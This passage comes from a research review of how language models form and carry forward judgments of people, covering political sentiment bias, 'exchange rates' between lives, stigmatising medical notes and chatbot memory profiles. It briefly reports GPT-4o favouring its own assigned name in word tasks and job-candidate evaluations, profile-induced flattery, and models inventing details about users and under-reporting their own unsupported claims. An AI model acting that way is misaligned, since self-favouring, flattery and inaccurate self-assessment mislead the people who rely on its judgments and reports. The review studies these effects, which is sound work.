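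Chetvergov and colleagues say their scores measure text, not anything inside the model. Their results support this caution. Placing the subject in a different situation moved the average scores by 0.34, while changing the language of the instructions moved them by 0.03. The kind of change made to the prompt explained 14 percent of the variation in these shifts, and the choice of model explained 1 percent.

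Since polite text can hide negative associations, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, measured associations in the model's predictions, before it writes anything. They put a target word t into a neutral template ("These words are associated: ...") and recorded the score z that the model gave to each word on a fixed list as the next word. They then converted the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the list:

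p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / Σ exp(z(w, t)), summed over every word w on the list

A word's pleasantness score is the average probability of the pleasant words on the list minus the average probability of the unpleasant ones. Suppose the target word is "wasp" and the probabilities are 0.1 each for "love" and "peace", 0.3 for "war" and 0.5 for "hatred". The score is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which indicates an unpleasant association.

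Hodel and colleagues tested GPT-2, Mistral-7B and a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions. The measure reproduced all ten associations they tested from research on people, including those between racial groups and pleasant or unpleasant words. It also predicted the models' outputs. For 399 words, it correlated at 0.73 with the ratings the instruction-trained Mistral gave when asked directly. But most of the material was ordinary words and sentences from film reviews, so it is unclear whether the measure works equally well for public figures.

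Neither method shows whether an attitude changes how a model understands new information. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) come closer to showing this in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 news sentences and asked seven models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the politician. If a sentence says that someone "contributed to solving this conflict", the answer shouldn't depend on who that person is.

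In every combination of model and language, changing only the politician's name in an otherwise identical text changed how positively the model read it. The models gave more positive readings for politicians of the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative ones for those of the right and far right. Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones from the same family. We would expect these results if a learned attitude were distorting an in-context evaluation.

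Knowledge about a politician can legitimately change what a sentence implies, though. For example, a promise to "restore order" means different things from different people. The researchers left out sentences that a new name would make false, but that doesn't remove every such case. But when they replaced the real names with invented ones, the models' answers became more consistent and in most cases slightly more accurate, so knowledge of the politicians seems to have hurt the answers more than it helped here.

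### Putting a price on lives

The most widely discussed ratings of nationalities come from forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes and scored the outcomes much as Gilg and colleagues scored tasks. They used these scores to calculate "exchange rates" between lives. GPT-4o appeared to value Nigerian lives about twenty times as highly as American ones, with Japanese lives in between.

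Critics objected that the question did not make clear that saving one group meant losing the other. The model had to choose which state of the world it would prefer, for example one in which 600 Christians are saved from a terminal illness or one in which 500 Muslims are, so it could treat the options as two pieces of news. When one critic rewrote the options to specify who would die in each case, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The order of the countries tested stayed the same.

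Mazeika replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world, and that stating the deaths outright changes the comparison. He also said that the rates came much closer to one to one when models reasoned before answering. That is a significant concession if the rates are supposed to predict important decisions, because models will often reason before making them.

In a later rerun with newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" the most of any category in the immigration test and "illegal aliens" the second least, although the two terms refer to largely the same people. The rating seems to depend on the phrase, and perhaps on the opinions of the people who usually use it.

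Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested stability more systematically in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices by themselves and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the smallest. Between two settings, the rates differed on average by a factor of about 1.55.

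In the same study, models also compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "cooler people" or is more democratic. Changing the writing task significantly changed Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 37 percent of tests, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10 percent. A rating checked only against a few rewordings can therefore look more stable than it is.

Even the direction of the supposed attitude varies. Trhlik and colleagues describe an audit by Kerche and colleagues in which GPT-4o-mini favoured richer countries, the "Global North", but the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models they tested themselves leaned towards the Global South on subjective questions. The texts in VIBE were more positive about Western subjects than others, while GPT-4o's exchange rates ranked American lives last among the countries compared. These studies used different models and different measures, and no single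 score for "Americans" would explain all the results.

The gaps can also shrink when the question is a concrete dilemma. In the rerun of the exchange rates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a Black life. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) put moral dilemmas to models directly and subtracted the rate of decisions against each group from the rate in its favour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +2.2 percentage points for white people and +1.4 for Black people. The newer version may have been trained differently, but the change of method probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less even, scoring −15.8 for Hispanic people.

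Equal treatment can also look like favouritism if the benchmark differs between groups. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) compared the value models put on an hour's delay in each country with income levels there. With one prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 25 dollars for most countries. Under the paper's method, this counted as overvaluing people's time in 98.1 percent of African countries.

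### Reporting, imitating and disliking

A chatbot that calls Roose manipulative might be reporting what his critics say or imitating the tone of the articles it learned from. Or it might have an attitude, meaning a stored evaluation of him that also affects decisions unrelated to those articles. The table lists the results we would expect if each explanation alone were true.

| Test | Reporting sources | Writing in their tone | Holding an attitude |
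|---|---|---|---|
| Supply only favourable articles | Answer becomes favourable | Wording may stay hostile | Answer stays partly negative |
| Ask for an encyclopedia entry instead of a forum post | Same criticisms | Hostility mostly disappears | Some negative slant remains |
| Ask for an unrelated decision, such as a loan | No effect | No effect | Worse outcome |

Researchers can check models' reports of other people's opinions. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' predictions of politicians' favourability with polls. The models overestimated Donald Trump's favourability relative to three of the polls, by roughly 10 to 15 percent in one case. Yet the models in Elbouanani and colleagues' study read sentences about right-wing politicians more negatively. This suggests that a model's estimate of public opinion and its own reading of a sentence can err in opposite directions,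 although the two studies tested different models.

Researchers can separate a model's tone from its stated position by comparing several kinds of response to the same material. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses politicians' social media posts. It asks each model five direct questions, including whether it agrees with the post and supports it, and also has the model write a reply and a comment. If a model declared support but wrote hostile replies, a questionnaire alone would miss the difference.

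The third explanation requires an effect on other decisions. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, report such an effect for the names of AI models. They gave GPT-4o a list of good and bad words and had it write "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. When it had no information about which model it was, it favoured "GPT" in 53 percent of its answers, close to chance. It did so in 94 percent when told that it was ChatGPT and in 0.2 percent when told that it was Gemini. The preference extended to companies and their chief executives, and affected how models evaluated job candidates.

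This evaluation affects more than the word task, but one line in the prompt reversed it, so it isn't a fixed opinion of GPT learned in training. In training, the model seems to have learned to favour whatever name it has been given, even an invented one. An effect on decisions therefore doesn't by itself show that the evaluation was learned, and researchers also need to vary what the prompt says about the name.

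The Mallon experiment suggests a good control for Roose. With web search off, a model could assess loan applications from Kevin Roose and from people with slightly misspelled versions of his name, which look similar but shouldn't activate what the model learned about him. The same test on equally famous journalists would show whether fame alone changes the decision. If Roose were the only journalist to do worse than his misspelled counterparts, researchers could use the partial patch suggested for name audits to test for a negative evaluation at his name, in layers before the information moves to later tokens. If only patching the whole activation helped, the model might instead be using some fact about him, as Llama 3.1 may have done with Mallon.

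## Judgments carried forward in notes and chatbot memory

A model that judged Sam harshly on Monday keeps no trace of that judgment in a new conversation on Tuesday. But if someone writes the judgment down and includes the note in Tuesday's prompt, that model or a different one can form the same judgment from the text. Medical records have long passed judgments between doctors in this way, because doctors often read their colleagues' notes about a patient before meeting them.

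### How a chart affects the next reader

Some medical notes cast doubt on a patient's honesty, blame the patient for being ill, or are plainly insulting. Estimates of how many notes contain such language depend on what researchers count. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* used a limited list of well-documented terms and found them in 2.5 percent of hospital admission notes, more often in notes about Black patients than White ones. A recent large study cited in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* found stigmatizing language in 42.8 to 59.1 percent of notes, depending on the type of note.

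To test whether such wording matters, researchers gave 413 medical students and residents (doctors in training) one of two notes about the same invented patient, a man with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. The neutral note said that he "still has 10/10 pain", while the stigmatising note said that he was "insisting" that he did. Readers of the stigmatising note had more negative attitudes towards him, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. Residents who read the stigmatising note also chose less intensive pain treatment (4.7 against 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7). The notes differed in about twenty places, so a typical chart might have a weaker effect.

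Many readers noticed the writer's hostility. Only 45 percent of those who read the stigmatising note thought its author had a neutral or positive attitude to the patient, compared with 88 percent of those who read the neutral note. As a group, readers of the stigmatising note still judged the patient more harshly than readers of the neutral note did. These group results don't show whether the readers who noticed the hostility were the ones it influenced.

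### One stigmatising sentence in a prompt

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They wrote neutral cases about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. For each case, they prepared 21 stigmatising changes, seven each to express doubt, blame the patient and malign the patient. They inserted 1, 4, 7, 14 or all 21 of these, and also tested 1, 4 and 7 of each type separately. With 128 combinations of patient characteristics, this made 1,920 prompts for each model and medical condition, or 69,120 in all.

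The models chose one of four treatment plans. For sickle cell disease, these were the same painkiller doses that the residents had been offered. The least intensive plan scored 0, the two intermediate ones 50 and the most intensive 100. Suppose a model recommends the most intensive plan for half of the 128 patients and an intermediate plan for the rest, so the average score is 75. If the wording moves 32 patients from the most intensive plan to an intermediate one, the average falls to 62.5.

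All nine models shifted towards less intensive care. A single sentence was enough for a statistically significant change, and more sentences produced a larger shift. Doubt had the largest effect on treatment, while blame most affected the models' answers to a questionnaire about the patient, on points such as how much they respected the patient and how likely the patient was to exaggerate.

The increasing effect is consistent with the models keeping a running total of evaluations as they read. But they received the question together with the note, so they could also have gathered the relevant phrases only when they had to answer. Huang and colleagues say the wording degrades the model's underlying representation of the patient, but they measured only its answers.

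Some of the changes also altered the facts. In one pair, a patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" becomes one who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A model that becomes more cautious may just be responding to "frequently". The experiment didn't include a second neutral wording, which would have shown how much rewording alone changes the decisions. A higher score also means more treatment, which isn't always better treatment.

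Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) had a better check on wording in *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, a study of referrals to joint specialists. They rephrased each of 30 cases three times and sent more than 200,000 queries to five models. When the patient was described as anxious, the models attributed the symptoms to psychological causes 13.1 percent of the time, up from 4.5 percent at baseline. A dismissive comment from the referring clinician made the models treat cases as less urgent. Race, socioeconomic status and language barriers had no detectable effect. Young and Matthews's audit of pain care also found no detectable racial gap.

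### Whether models pass the wording on

Models also write notes, so they could copy a stigmatising phrase from one record into the next. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of AI-drafted notes with the versions clinicians signed, doesn't establish whether models do this. It examined 66,297 note sections from clinics in California and found terms from a list of stigmatising language in 21.4 percent of the drafts and 24.0 percent of the final versions. Clinicians added at least one listed term to 5,453 sections and removed at least one from 3,307.

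The AI tools wrote these drafts from recordings of visits, not from old charts, so the study didn't test copying between records. The word list is also very broad. "Control" and "believes" account for more than half of all the matches in the drafts, but a note that a patient's blood pressure is under control doesn't stigmatise the patient. Still, clinicians often left listed terms in place. Of the drafts that contained one, 83 percent still had one after editing.

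Huang and colleagues came closer to testing whether stigma remains after a rewrite. They gave models definitions of the three types of stigmatising language and told them to rewrite the notes neutrally before choosing a treatment. This reduced the bias less than having the models reason for longer about the original notes. The models presumably left some of the stigma in. A direct test would be to give a model an old chart with one stigmatising sentence, ask for a new note, and count how often the sentence or its implication reappears.

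Summaries can also change the impression a record gives without using insulting words. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) had models summarise 617 descriptions of older people's care needs, each in a male and a female version. Llama 3 treated the two versions alike. Gemma's summaries were more negative about men and more explicit about their health problems, and more often understated women's needs. The more negative summary might help the person it describes, because care services allocate support according to need. Someone who measured only sentiment could therefore misjudge which gender the summaries disadvantage.

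### From a conversation to a saved profile

A chatbot with memory keeps notes on its users. Commercial systems differ in their details, but the pipeline in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) shows the main steps. The system splits a user's past conversations into chunks, and a language model lists what each chunk reveals about the user, with a reason and a confidence score for each entry. The system drops entries with scores below 0.4 and merges those that overlap. When the user sends a new prompt, a model picks out the entries that seem relevant, and the system adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A simpler system can skip the selection and add all the entries to the start of every conversation.

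In the first step, a passing remark can be recorded as a trait. Zhang and colleagues asked people to check entries extracted from real and synthetic conversations, then had GPT-5.4 sort the reasons for 1,225 doubtful ones. In 53.9 percent, the model that extracted the entry had generalised too far, for example by recording that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. In another 16.1 percent, it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as the work experience in a fictional cover letter. These percentages are rough because the checkers often disagreed with one another. The same kinds of error could turn one angry message into "User is hostile", or record a fictional villain's traits as the novelist's own.

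Models also add details that nobody gave them. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve models three facts about each of 150 invented users and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday present. Between 35 and 49 percent of each model's claims about the users were stereotypes or had no basis. Some tasks, such as describing the user's apartment, practically required invention, so these rates don't measure how much invented detail a memory system would save.

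A small follow-up test with saved profiles is more relevant. Over eight rounds of conversation, nine of the twelve models accumulated inferred details at a steady rate, typically 5 to 15 per round. The five that accumulated them fastest removed only 0.4 to 5 percent of their earlier inferences. But the test had just two users, and the prompt told the models to preserve what they had already saved.

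### How saved profiles change later answers

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, measured how a user profile affects models' accuracy on questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model has to say what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy. The system prompt contained either no profile, a profile of a privileged user, or a profile of a user with fewer resources and more obstacles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the fifteen models.

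| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Profiles significantly changed accuracy in 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. Several of the stronger models did better for advantaged users, though having any profile often mattered more than which one it was. Advice about users' own feelings also differed by demographic group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, gave worse advice to women and non-binary users than to men.

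Facts about the user changed how the model interpreted Kevin. This resembles the spillover between people in moral verdicts, but the profiles described the user's circumstances, such as money and connections, not whether the user was a good person.

The form in which a system stores information may also matter. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested user profiles and retrieved memories separately and together. A profile alone lowered the score for avoiding irrelevant personalisation by 2.05 points, while retrieved memories alone lowered it by 0.01. With both, the estimated drop was 1.70 points, which is 0.36 less than the sum of the separate effects, so the memories partly offset the effect of the profile. Memories didn't help with flattery. Profiles lowered the score for avoiding flattery by 2.08 points, and memories lowered it by 0.56.

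Users don't reliably prefer answers written with memory either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred them in 38.7 percent of comparisons and preferred answers written without memory in 41.9 percent. When the prompt pushed the model to personalise more, the share preferring answers without memory rose to 49.3 percent.

None of these experiments tested the effect of a saved evaluation of someone's character on its own. Models already give slightly better-rated answers to people whose messages sound warm, and a saved entry such as "User is rude" could lead to lower-rated answers even when that person's later messages are polite.

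### How Dana's doubt disappears

Suppose a chatbot's memory stores information about its user and the people the user mentions. A homeowner tells the chatbot about an argument in the street, and months later asks it to help choose a plumber.

| Stage | Text | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "Dana thinks she saw Sam kick the dog, but it was dark." | Nothing |
| Extracted entry | "Sam kicked a dog." | Dana and her doubt |
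| Merged profile | "Sam is cruel to animals." | That it was one occasion |
| Later prompt | "Sam is cruel to animals. Which plumber should I hire?" | Any sign that the entry began as a rumour |

The losses come partly from the purpose of a profile. Zhang and colleagues define a user attribute as a stable, long-term statement that doesn't depend on context. If a system applies the same standard to Sam, an uncertain report about one evening doesn't qualify, so the system has to leave it out or make it more definite.

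In the later conversation, the entry comes before every mention of Sam, so a model could attach the bad evaluation to his name each time. Patching at the name might then show that the evaluation lowered his ranking. It could not show that the original witness was unsure, because that information was never in the prompt.

Corrections become harder too. If Dana later says that it was somebody else, a model can match her correction to the original sentence, provided that sentence was saved. If the model has only "Sam is cruel to animals", nothing links that entry to her correction, and the model may save both.

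### Recording what happened and who said it

One remedy is to record behaviour and its circumstances instead of a trait. Patients and clinicians who contributed to *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* objected to labels such as "noncompliant" and preferred an explanation, for example that a patient misses insulin doses because there is no refrigerator at work. The neutral notes in the experiments on residents and models took much the same approach, so there is good evidence that wording a note carefully from the start makes a difference. Rewording it afterwards is less reliable, at least when a model does it for itself.

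For chatbots, a researcher could save "User swore in two messages on 3 March" in one profile and "User is hostile" in another, then compare the replies to the same polite question. A note that only describes behaviour can still be unfair, as "Sam kicked a dog" would be if Dana was mistaken.

Keeping the source would help Sam, but it can harm a patient. *Beyond Words*, a guide to teaching medical students about charts, contrasts a patient "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The second version keeps the source but makes the pain sound doubtful. Huang and colleagues list "claims" and "insists" as expressions of doubt, which was the type of language that reduced treatment most. In Zhou and colleagues' data, "states" was the listed term that clinicians added most often, but a word count doesn't show whether the clinicians were being careful or sceptical.

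Patients are the best source on their own pain, whereas Dana was guessing about someone else in the dark. A memory system could store the source, date and degree of certainty in separate fields for every entry. Attribution would then be routine, not reserved for people someone distrusts. Omar and colleagues similarly recommend separating clinical evidence from interpretation, but they did not test whether this improves decisions.

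### Checking, correcting and deleting entries

People can sometimes correct a record if they can read it. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act requires that patients have free, real-time online access to their clinical notes, according to *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*. One survey found that about 10 percent of patients who read their records felt judged or offended. But a correction helps only if it replaces the old wording everywhere, because, according to *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, stigmatising terms can be copied forward and seen by many clinicians.

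Checking entries before a system uses them looks promising. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on human judgments to flag unsupported entries, which the original model then revised or removed. In a trial with 250 entries, the share that people accepted rose from 58 percent to above 90 percent. In a separate test, the classifier caught about 93 percent of the problematic entries, but about four in ten of the entries it flagged were fine. Hired annotators judged the entries, although the users themselves would know better whether an entry was true.

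A model's own account of its errors is a poor substitute. Qwen3-8B classified 13.0 percent of its claims about users as unsupported, while the independent judge in Sun and colleagues' study classified 48.7 percent that way. Letting users see and check what a chatbot remembers also doesn't protect Sam, who can't see the homeowner's chatbot memory and probably doesn't know that it mentions him.

Training can also make models less sensitive to profiles. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples that favoured correct answers uninfluenced by irrelevant personal details. In Gemma-2-2B, a 5.5-point advantage for privileged users became a 2.3-point disadvantage, and in Qwen-3-1.7B, the advantage fell from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions. This approach suits irrelevant details better than relevant but false ones. For example, a dog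 owner choosing a dog-sitter would want the model to use an entry about a sitter's cruelty, even though such an entry could be false.

Expiry has the least evidence behind it. Sun and colleagues' follow-up suggests that some models rarely remove old inferences on their own, but it did not test automatic deletion. A system could delete evaluations of character after a set period unless new evidence supported them, while keeping lasting facts such as allergies. This would also delete some harsh entries that are true. If Sam did kick the dog, someone who hires him a year later to look after a pet would miss a useful warning.
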